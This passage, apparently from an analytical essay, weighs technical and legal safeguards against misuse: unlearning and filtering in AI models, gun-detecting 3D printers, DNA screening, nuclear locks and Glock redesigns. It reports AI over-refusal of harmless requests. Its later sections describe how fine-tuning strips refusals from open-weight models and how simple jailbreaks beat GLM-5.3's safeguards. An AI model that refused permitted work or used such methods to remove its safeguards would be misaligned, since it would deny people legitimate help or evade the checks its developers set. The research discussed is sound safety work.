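The method tolerates mistakes in labelling, which are inevitable with billions of documents. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change it more than the rest of the network. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested this by labelling only half of their data. They measured how much normal training a model would need to predict text on a forbidden subject equally well. After ordinary filtering the figure was 85 per cent, because the unlabelled half had taught the model most of what it was supposed to miss. With removable modules it was 60 per cent. (Much of what remains is probably general skill with language, which helps with any subject.)

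Roland and colleagues gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. They could switch on any combination, so a virologist might get the virology module without the others. With accurate labels, the results were close to those of five separately filtered models and required a fifth as much training. The method also worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But they acknowledge that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a desirable one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

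These techniques have to be used from the start of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from a finished model instead. The model is a mixture of experts, a common design in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. They copy the sub-networks that hazardous text relies on most, train the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, and then delete the copies. A light clean-up removes some of what is left.

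On Qwen3.5, one of the models tested, deleting the copies lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48 percentage points and the score on a broad test of general knowledge by less than three. After the clean-up, the model scored 32 per cent on WMDP-Bio. Further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary material raised this only to 43 per cent, while a model treated with the best rival method rose from 44 to 78 per cent, close to the original 83. This shows that the removal can last when a customer adapts the model for innocent purposes, but someone trying to restore the knowledge would choose different training material.

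### Unlearning and the trouble with chemistry

The rival method is a form of unlearning, which changes a trained model's parameters so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Developers want it to work because it costs much less than training a new model. The usual difficulty is that the same parameters serve many purposes. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a problem called concept bleeding, in which a change aimed at hazardous science also makes the model worse at harmless science because the two share vocabulary and reasoning.

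Unlearning can also be shallower than it looks. People routinely compress models by storing each parameter less precisely, to run them on cheaper computers. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found in experiments that existing unlearning methods fail when models are compressed to four bits per parameter, so a user can undo the unlearning without trying to.

Unlearning is especially hard in chemistry. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI in the field, explains that whether a piece of chemical knowledge is dangerous depends on its context. A chemical engineer, for example, has to know how phosgene behaves in order to keep it away from people. A model can warn a cleaner against mixing two products only if it has learned that they give off a poisonous gas. If a developer removed everything a poisoner might want, the model would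 lose much of what makes it useful to a safety officer.

If a developer removed only complete recipes for weapons, a capable model might still work out part of one from the general principles that chemistry students need to learn. However, Alampara and colleagues note that much of a chemist's skill, such as sensing when an experiment is about to go wrong, is hard to put into words. This is a natural obstacle to misuse, because even a model trained on everything written about chemistry may leave an amateur with a lot to learn at the bench.

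### What the good use does not need

If the harmful use requires a property that the good use does not, a designer can in principle remove that property and leave legitimate users no worse off. If the good use requires every property that the harmful use does, any change that prevents the harm also damages the good use.

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium, but most reactors don't. A knife's long point is needed for stabbing but not for most cooking, and the poison in old household gas wasn't needed for heating. Harmful and useful purposes both depend on the nitrogen in fertiliser and on a handgun's power to wound. Even when most users don't need a dangerous feature, a few may, as some high-performance reactors and vaccine laboratories do. A designer can then give most people the safer version and keep the dangerous one for a small group, which makes access control much less burdensome than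 if everyone needed the dangerous one.

Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous meets the condition fairly well. It appears in a small share of documents, and lawyers, programmers and even most biologists would never miss it. The experiments on filtering support this, but they tested knowledge of related and mostly harmless facts. They therefore do not show how much harder an attack would become. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, because an attacker could learn the ordinary biology they need from a filtered model. The protection filtering gives depends on how much the missing details would hinder an attacker.

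The ability to find software flaws is hard to separate from useful programming skills. To find a flaw, a model has to work out what a program will do with input that its author did not expect. A programmer needs the same skill to fix the program or write it properly. A model develops this skill by learning to read and write code, which is among the most valuable things it does, rather than from any small collection of documents.

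Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity from their models and measured how well a model predicted research papers on the subject. Jin and colleagues also removed it, but relied largely on multiple-choice questions to test the result. A model could do badly on both measures and still spot a mistake in a program. The problem of supplied material is worse here than in biology, because a filtered biology model is dangerous only if somebody finds the right papers for it, whereas anyone who asks a model to look for a flaw normally supplies the program.

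A developer might try to leave out only the next step, turning a flaw into a working attack. That would inconvenience fewer people, because most programmers never do it. But security teams regularly do, to find out which flaws are serious enough to repair first.

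## Can the thing tell a good use from a bad one?

When a good use and a bad use need the same ability, a designer can keep the ability and try to make the product block misuse. A gun that checked its target before firing would work this way, and a chatbot trained to decline some requests already does. In 2026, New York and California passed laws that would require something similar of 3D printers, which build solid objects from thin layers of plastic or another material.

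### Printers that look for guns

A 3D printer works from a digital design, which a program divides into layers and converts into instructions for the printer. Designs for guns and gun parts are widely available online. Someone who makes a gun at home avoids the background check at a licensed dealer, and the gun usually has no serial number, so the police struggle to trace it.

New York acted first, in a budget bill that became law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) prohibits a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames, any major component, and parts that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law also covers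 machines that carve objects out of solid material. The definition in California's law, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), is very similar but mentions only firearms and machine-gun conversion devices.

The software has to recognise an object, not work out what anyone intends. That is much easier than distinguishing murder from self-defence. Since California already bans people from making guns without a manufacturer's licence, the object is good evidence of an offence. But read literally, both definitions require the printer to clear every file before printing it, so the printer must hold any file the software cannot classify.

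Neither state requires anything of printer manufacturers yet. In New York, a working group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write rules. A ban on selling printers without the software follows one year later, so it could begin in 2029. If the experts conclude that the technology is not feasible, the state need not write any rules until they conclude that it is. The ban, in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), exempts licensed gunsmiths, but only after the attorney general has checked their state and federal licences.

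California's bill lost its fixed deadlines in the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analyses the June draft, which would have banned the sale of printers without gun-blocking software from December 2029. Under the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September, the ban depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for the software. If a published standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to write its own rules, and the ban begins a year after that. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking. The ban could therefore begin as late as 2032, or not at all.

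The main supporter of California's bill was Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group. It cites data from 20 American cities with five years of records, where police recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to an NPR report carried by WUFT (2025). The increase is closer to 900 per cent than the 1,000 per cent Everytown claims, and printed guns were a small share of the guns recovered. The Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* notes that a broader federal count of privately made guns rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, but that this count does not show how many were printed.

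Everytown argues that earlier laws punish people after they have made a gun, whereas a printer can stop them from making one. That matters most for people who cannot legally buy a gun. Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) mentions an 18-year-old in San Jose who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom. Everytown also told the state's senators that the necessary technology already exists. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, agrees. Such software could compare each design's shape and dimensions with a library of known gun parts and reject close matches. New York's law allows the state to build such a library, including scans of guns the police have seized.

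In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, predicted that the software would block lawful printing and still let determined people print guns. Identifying gun parts is difficult partly because parts of many shapes can perform a gun's few simple mechanical functions, and some of those shapes also have innocent uses. Rory Mir of EFF told the Associated Press that the software might mistake a harmless pipe for a gun part, or a wall hanger for a conversion device.

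Many people who make or use printers share these doubts. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reported that David Tobin, who led the campaign against the bill, described dozens of people speaking against it at one hearing. The Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation in both states, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, said "it's not going to work" and called it mostly a political statement. Both legislatures seem to have been unsure too, since they included a way out in case the technology proves infeasible.

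Colorado's new law instead punishes people who knowingly print working guns or components, according to Thubron's *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*. A jury, unlike a printer, can hear evidence about what someone knew and meant to do, but only after the gun has been made.

### Ninety-nine guns and 9,999 other things

California's June draft would have required standards for how many guns a detector may miss and how many innocent designs it may block. Neither the final law nor New York's mentions these standards, though regulators could still set limits. The limit on blocking innocent designs matters a great deal because almost everything people print is innocent.

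Nobody knows how accurate a detector would be under either law, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose people send 1,000,000 jobs to their printers and 100 are for guns. The detector catches 99 per cent of the gun jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore blocks 99 gun jobs and 9,999 others, so only about 1 per cent of its blocks are correct. Each other row in the table changes one number.

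| What changes | Gun jobs blocked | Innocent jobs blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| The detector catches every gun job | 100 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| It wrongly flags only one innocent job in 10,000 | 99 | 100 | about 50% |
| 10,000 of the million jobs are for guns | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

The share of blocks that are correct depends mostly on how the rate of false alarms compares with the share of jobs that are for guns. Catching every gun instead of nearly every gun makes almost no difference. If one job in 10,000 is for a gun, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one innocent job in 10,000 for even half of its blocks to be correct. At that rate of gun jobs, a detector truthfully advertised as 99 per cent accurate could still be wrong in 99 out of 100 of its blocks.

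The detector could still be worthwhile. In the top row, it blocks about 101 innocent jobs for every gun job, so using it makes sense if stopping one gun job does more than about 101 times as much good as finishing one innocent job. That is possible, since a gun can kill someone and most people can do without a plastic bracket. The case for the detector is also stronger than the earlier case for a model that refused every email, because the detector lets 99 per cent of innocent jobs through.

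However, the mistakes would not be spread evenly. Someone who prints pipe fittings for a living might get the same false alarm every week, while someone who prints chess pieces might never get one. The 99 per cent is also likely to be too optimistic, because manufacturers would probably test the detector on designs they already know, and people who want a gun have a reason to look for a design it has not been tested on.

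### Why banknotes are easier

Many colour copiers are already designed to block one misuse, the copying of banknotes. Since the 1990s, central banks have printed a pattern of small circles on many banknotes, and these copiers will not copy a page on which they detect it. In 2004, users found that Photoshop, Adobe's image-editing program, would not open pictures of some banknotes, because Adobe had added a detector supplied by a group of central banks.

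Copiers can refuse to copy banknotes partly because the people who design the notes want copiers to recognise them. A central bank can put the same distinctive mark on hundreds of millions of notes, and the mark is very unlikely to appear by chance in other images, so false alarms should be rare. The few people they inconvenience, such as artists and teachers, can usually manage without a perfect copy. The designer of a printed gun has no reason to add a mark that would help a printer reject it.

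Counterfeiters also have less freedom than gunmakers to change their designs. Shops will refuse a forged note that doesn't look real, but a printed gun can look like anything as long as it fires. As EFF put it while New York was considering its bill, firearms are not "a highly specific design like paper currency".

### Checking the order and the customer

Companies that make DNA have a harder time telling good uses from bad ones than copiers do, but they can ask their customers questions. A researcher sends a company a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Most orders are harmless, but a few could help someone make a dangerous germ or toxin.

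Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the usual two-step procedure from a supplier's point of view. Software first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory can therefore receive a sequence that the company would not send to a stranger.

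The second step can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose that software with the error rates in the table's top row screens a million DNA orders, 100 of them from people who intend harm. It flags 10,098 orders, of which 99 are dangerous. If the company's staff clear 99 per cent of the flagged innocent orders and catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, they refuse 89 dangerous orders and 100 innocent ones. Nearly half of the refusals are correct, compared with 1 per cent if the company refused every flagged order, but ten more dangerous orders get through.

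The staff would have to investigate more than 10,000 customers to achieve this. Gammack accepts that screening is expensive and delays some orders. Laboratories can plan around a delay, and they have colleagues and published work that a supplier can check. A hobbyist who wants to print a coat hook won't want to wait and has no such record to show. New York's exemption for gunsmiths includes a check on the customer, but it happens only once, before the sale, and doesn't help anyone else whose design the software misjudges.

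Matching also works best when the danger looks like something already on a list. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University explains that, under the American guidance that applied until October 2026, suppliers looked for orders whose best match was a regulated pathogen or toxin. AI tools can now redesign a protein so that it does the same job with an unfamiliar sequence. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that existing screening software could not reliably detect toxins redesigned in this way. After the developers updated their software, it caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. This result is encouraging, and more than anyone can yet show for printers, but it does not measure how many harmless sequences the software flags.

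The American screening standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 from judging what a sequence resembles to judging what it does. Eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the promised guidance, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that regulators build on existing tests of what screening systems can do, developed by NIST, the US standards agency. Printer manufacturers will need similar tests before anyone can judge whether their software is feasible.

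Until recently, much of this screening was voluntary. On 5 November 2026, the US government published a policy requiring federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that these suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders, and that the government will phase in the requirement over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder, but criticises it for covering only scientists with federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend coverage to everyone else. A Senate bill introduced in January would require all suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal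 Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

### Judging the answer instead of the person

AI companies used to concentrate on the user's intentions. OpenAI trained its models to decide whether a request was harmful and then either answer it fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe sending OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although the details would have been just as useful to a bomber however the request was worded.

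Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI replaced this method with "safe completions", where the main question is how much harm an answer could enable. OpenAI's policy forbids answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, such as detailed instructions or troubleshooting, but allows more general information. For instance, someone who asks how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods.

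The training has two stages. The model first learns from examples in which another model reasons about the written policy and then chooses one of three responses: a full answer, a limited answer without the operational details, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, and other models score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*). The reward is the product of the two scores:

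*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose somebody asks for help with a hazardous procedure, and each answer's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. With invented scores, full instructions might get 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points the user to licensed training might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give that kind of answer. Extra helpfulness therefore cannot compensate for a severe breach of the policy. A minor breach removes only part of the reward, so the model also learns that some mistakes are worse than others.

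To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe on the rest. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with the new method. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Of the unsafe answers to biology questions, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's had the potential for moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

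Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how answers were scored. A flat refusal received the lowest score, 1 out of 4, while a response that offered only safety advice could receive 2, so a model that learned to add such advice would look more helpful even if users learned little from it. Human reviewers' judgements are more convincing, because the reviewers did not use OpenAI's policy or its scoring system. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the old one. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of cases and the old one in 30 per cent. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is weaker evidence for the method, since those models differ in many other ways.

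Judging the answer is easier than judging the person because the model can examine the whole answer but only what the user chooses to reveal about themselves. The printer laws rely on the same advantage. This advantage disappears when the answer is harmless in itself, as with the text of a phishing email. Intentions still matter, so if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would give to somebody else.

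### People who are refused by mistake

Safe completions can turn a wrongful refusal into an answer that is too vague. A licensed fireworks technician who needs exact figures gets the same general advice as a bomber, because the method limits the details for both. This is still better than no answer, and the technician can ask the manufacturer for the figures. General advice is less satisfactory for someone whose whole job depends on the restricted details.

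Early chatbots made cruder mistakes, such as refusing harmless questions that contained alarming words. In 2023, researchers tested Meta's Llama 2 on 250 such questions, including how to "kill" a computer program, and it fully refused 38 per cent of them. A model that understands the question should not make this mistake. Cases are harder when even an expert who understands the request cannot tell whether it is innocent.

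Defensive work in computer security often resembles an attack, which is partly why OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model. The safeguards on Anthropic's public model barely lowered its score on a test of scientific research tasks. But a safeguard can have very little effect on average and still seriously hinder people whose work resembles an attack, and a company that reports only an average would miss this problem.

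When misuse is rare, even filters that make few mistakes can refuse far more innocent requests than dangerous ones. One set of filters that Wybitul examined wrongly refuses about 0.5 per cent of requests. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous (another invented figure), those filters refuse about 5,000 innocent requests in every million to stop at most ten dangerous ones. That could easily be worthwhile to prevent a biological weapon, but not to prevent a minor fraud that a bank would probably catch anyway.

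### What more context would cost

A more capable model should be better at judging what it can see. Yuan and colleagues think their method suits stronger models especially well, because they can work out how to give a useful answer without the dangerous part. Better software might also recognise that a curved piece of plastic is a wall hanger, or that an unfamiliar protein would be toxic. Reducing false alarms from one in 100 to one in 10,000 would greatly change the result in the printer example, as the table shows.

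Even a very intelligent model can't tell a student from a poisoner if both type exactly the same words, unless it knows more about them. As Narayanan and Kapoor warned, collecting that information would put people's privacy at risk.

EFF makes a similar objection to the printer laws. If a printer sends every design to a company's computers to be checked, the company could end up with copies of artists' work and manufacturers' unreleased products, which hackers might steal or governments might demand. Software inside the printer could check designs without sending them out. However, New York's law requires safeguards against unauthorised access to its library of gun designs, so a manufacturer could not simply copy the library into every printer. The printer would need a way to recognise the gun designs without storing them in usable form.

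DNA customers give up less privacy, because they already have to send the supplier the sequence and an address. Cryptographic systems such as SecureDNA can reduce the loss further by searching an order for known hazards without revealing the rest of it. This keeps the comparison of a sequence with a list private, but an investigator still has to ask why a customer needs the sequence.

Record-keeping is another way to use context. The GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for suppliers to keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that the first check missed. As with AI, looking for a culprit after an attack is easier than predicting who will attack. The signatories also expect traceability to deter misuse. Records raise privacy concerns too, but a supplier could keep them sealed until investigators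 need them, whereas software that judges requests has to examine every one.

Even complete records would only show what somebody had said and done so far. A person might print a gun as a hobby, with no thought of hurting anyone, and use it in a quarrel two years later. No check at the time of printing could have detected the intention to hurt someone, because it did not yet exist.

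## Does the safeguard survive an owner who wants it gone?

Even a safeguard that judges every use correctly is no help once the owner has removed it, and somebody planning a crime may have weeks in private to work on removing it. Nuclear weapons probably have the best protection against such a person, but only part of that protection is inside the weapon.

### Locks and guards on nuclear weapons

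American nuclear weapons engineers follow what they call the always/never rule. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president has authorised it, and must never detonate otherwise. This is much like the National Academy of Engineering's standard for a handgun, with the president as the only authorised user.

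Several features serve the "never" half of the rule. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which normally has to push inwards evenly from all sides to start the nuclear reaction. In a plane crash or a fire, the explosive might go off at a single point. A weapon is "one-point safe" if this lopsided push cannot cause a significant nuclear explosion. According to the newsletter computer.rip (2023), all such weapons are now one-point safe. The American standard allows at most a one in a million chance that such an accident will produce a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Other features keep stray electricity, such as lightning, away from the parts that set off the explosive. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, says engineers learned what a safe design needs from more than 60 years of accidents, incidents and tests.

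Permissive action links address unauthorised use. They are coded locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming or launching the weapon. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. Some weapons also destroy their own critical parts if they detect tampering.

Before designers put locks inside nuclear weapons, the military protected them mainly by keeping the nuclear core apart from the rest of the weapon, in a vault that few people could enter. Built-in locks added to this kind of custody but did not replace it. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Department of Defense screens these people's backgrounds and health, and keeps checking on them afterwards. If thieves get past the guards, the guards have orders to do whatever is necessary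 to recover the weapon at once. So the lock presumably has to resist a skilled team only until soldiers arrive.

These devices prevent accidents and unauthorised use, but they do not protect the people at the target from a lawful order to fire, however unwise. The president has sole authority to give that order, and the codes exist to carry it out. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, an advocacy group's brief, accepted that the American arsenal was technically safe, meaning fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion, but thought it was impossible to make the weapons safe in the fullest sense.

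### A pistol that is harder to convert

The owner of an ordinary pistol can alter it unsupervised. A semi-automatic pistol fires one shot for each pull of the trigger, but a small illegal device can make some models fire continuously. People often call it a Glock switch, after the pistols it is best known for fitting. American law treats the device itself as a machine gun, and possessing one can carry a sentence of up to ten years in prison. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives nevertheless took 5,454 conversion devices into custody from 2017 to 2021, compared with 814 in the previous five years. Closer police attention may explain some of the rise, but it is too large to dismiss.

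Several governments concluded that Glock should change the gun. Chicago sued the company in March 2024, alleging that it had long known about the problem and refused to make meaningful design changes (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison tells Glock to preserve evidence*, 2024). Minnesota filed its own suit that December. Its announcement, *Attorney General Ellison sues Glock for making and selling handguns* (2024), alleges that the company's founder demonstrated a conversion device in 1988. The Shooting Wire, a trade publication, lists New Jersey, Seattle and Baltimore among others taking legal action.

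In October 2025, the head of a large Glock retailer announced that Glock would replace nearly all its older pistols with a new "V Series" and speculated that the new guns would not accept a switch, according to Smoking Gun's *Facing Pressure, Glock Is Set to Phase Out Current Pistols*. The new guns went on sale in January 2026. American Rifleman's *Glock Unveils Its GEN6, V-Series Pistols*, a sympathetic article, describes them as more difficult, "though not impossible", to convert. It also gives a legal motive for the change, which was that opponents could no longer complain that Glock had done nothing. Everytown called the change an important step but insisted that the new design must actually prevent easy conversion.

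The safeguard may not survive. Early in 2026, *Glock's New V-Series Just Hit a Major Problem*, an article on a gun-owners' website, repeated reports that people had already adapted switches to the new pistols. These reports are weak evidence, and a switch that fits might still be harder to make or less reliable. Crime figures cannot settle the question yet, because the new pistols have been on sale for less than a year and the old ones, which the redesign does not affect, are still widespread. Glock made more than half a million pistols for the American market in 2021 alone, not counting imports, according to a legal complaint described in AmmoLand's *Maryland Defends Glock Ban by Treating Common Pistols Like Machine Guns* (2026).

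Three states have meanwhile passed laws against selling pistols that are easy to convert:

- **California** has barred licensed dealers from selling them since 1 July 2026. The US Justice Department sued the same day, and a judge denied its request for an emergency order without finally deciding the case. Gun-rights groups then asked a judge who had earlier blocked parts of California's handgun rules to suspend this law too, with a hearing set for 4 September, according to AmmoLand's *California’s New Glock Ban Returns to Judge Who Blocked Handgun Roster* (2026).
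- **Maryland** will ban making, selling, buying or receiving them from 1 January 2027, with up to three years in prison for a first offence. People may keep the ones they own. In September, a federal judge refused to block the law while a challenge proceeds, as CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect* reported. Glock filed its own suit in November, according to Knighton (2026), in *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*.
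- **Connecticut** banned the sale of newly made pistols that people can "readily" convert. A federal judge blocked the law on 30 September, calling it "likely unconstitutional", according to Keller (2026), in *Glock Wins Bid To Block Conn. Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*.

The challengers in Maryland argue that a state cannot ban a popular, otherwise lawful handgun just because criminals might illegally attach something to it. Maryland replies that it may treat these pistols differently because of what they can be converted into. Higher courts will probably have to decide who is right.

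Glock argued that Connecticut's ban on convertible pistols should not cover its pistols and that, if it did, the law was too vague, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*. The company also said that officials had given no clear answer when asked which pistols were illegal. The difficulty extends beyond this law, because how "readily" something can be converted is a matter of degree. American Rifleman makes the point that, with enough modifications, anything can be converted into something else. A useful standard for tamper resistance therefore has to specify who is doing the tampering, with what tools and for how long. AI researchers have run into the same problem.

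### Training that an owner can undo

Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's screening programs, and the model's own refusals are only slightly harder to remove. Developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting its parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them further. A little more training can weaken the refusals while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, customers who retrain a model on harmless material sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident.

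Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to remove them, then adjusts the model so that the attempt would be less effective. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues accept in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal burdensome.

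So far, removing a model's safeguards is not very hard. Researchers who invent a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps of retraining, each a small adjustment to the model. A likely reason is that inventors prepare their models for a narrow range of attacks, and outsiders try different ones. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data has held up better. Even if a safeguard survives thousands of steps, an attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars in computing to remove it.

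In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tests more consistent. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective version of each. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were.

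For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score for willingness to give harmful answers above 0.74, including five models that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks. The models were fairly small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters. Willingness to give harmful answers is also not quite the same as the ability to help someone do serious harm.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

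Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers had usually tested how often an open-weight model refused dangerous requests, which shows little about what the model will do after someone has retrained it.

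They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, and trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat.

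Retraining removed almost all of the refusals, with no general loss of ability. In biology, the retrained model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by a single point. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, and none of the models could complete a set of simulated network attacks without hints.

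Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might do better. But they did not retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way, which may have exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was by comparison.

This test was much more informative than counting refusals, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a similar one before release. But the safeguard failed almost completely. OpenAI justified releasing the model by arguing that it was not capable enough to be very dangerous without a safeguard. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the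 "High" level.

### A more capable model

A year later, on 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 but held back the parameters because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it published them on 28 August. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework jointly with Z.ai, present this as a responsible staged release in which vetted security partners tested the model first.

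Anthropic was much more critical of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that Anthropic's researchers also altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but the result fits what Hossain and colleagues found.

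OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss would not work here, at least for cybersecurity. In a test of attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. The defenders who got Mythos Preview in April therefore had a head start of less than five months over anyone who could download a model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can download GLM-5.3 too.

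The model needs at least 217 gigabytes, which rules out ordinary home computers, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of such large models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But the model's size is a weak obstacle, because people can rent the hardware.

### Custody, copying and repair

A nuclear weapon, a pistol and an AI model differ in how hard the safeguard is to remove and in what happens before and after someone removes it.

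| | Who has custody | What removing the safeguard takes | Can others reuse one person's success? | Can the maker repair units already released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | The armed forces | Getting past the guards, then defeating the lock before they return | Hardly, since each weapon needs its own theft | Yes, because the government still has it |
| Glock pistol | The owner | A small illegal device | Partly, since a design can spread but every gun needs a device | Only if the owner cooperates |
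| Open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | Usually a modest amount of retraining | Yes, by downloading the altered copy | No, because owners can ignore a new version |
| Closed model | The company | Tricking the model or stealing its parameters | Tricks can spread until the company blocks them | Yes, for every customer at once |

A safeguard is much harder to maintain when one person who removes it can share the result with everyone else. Suppose that 1,000 people want to remove a safeguard and each has a 1 per cent chance of managing it. If each person has to succeed alone, about ten will. If the first to succeed shares the result, all 1,000 get it unless every one of them fails, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Suppose that a better safeguard cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent. Only about one person would then succeed working alone, but with sharing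 there is still a 63 per cent chance that everybody gets the result.

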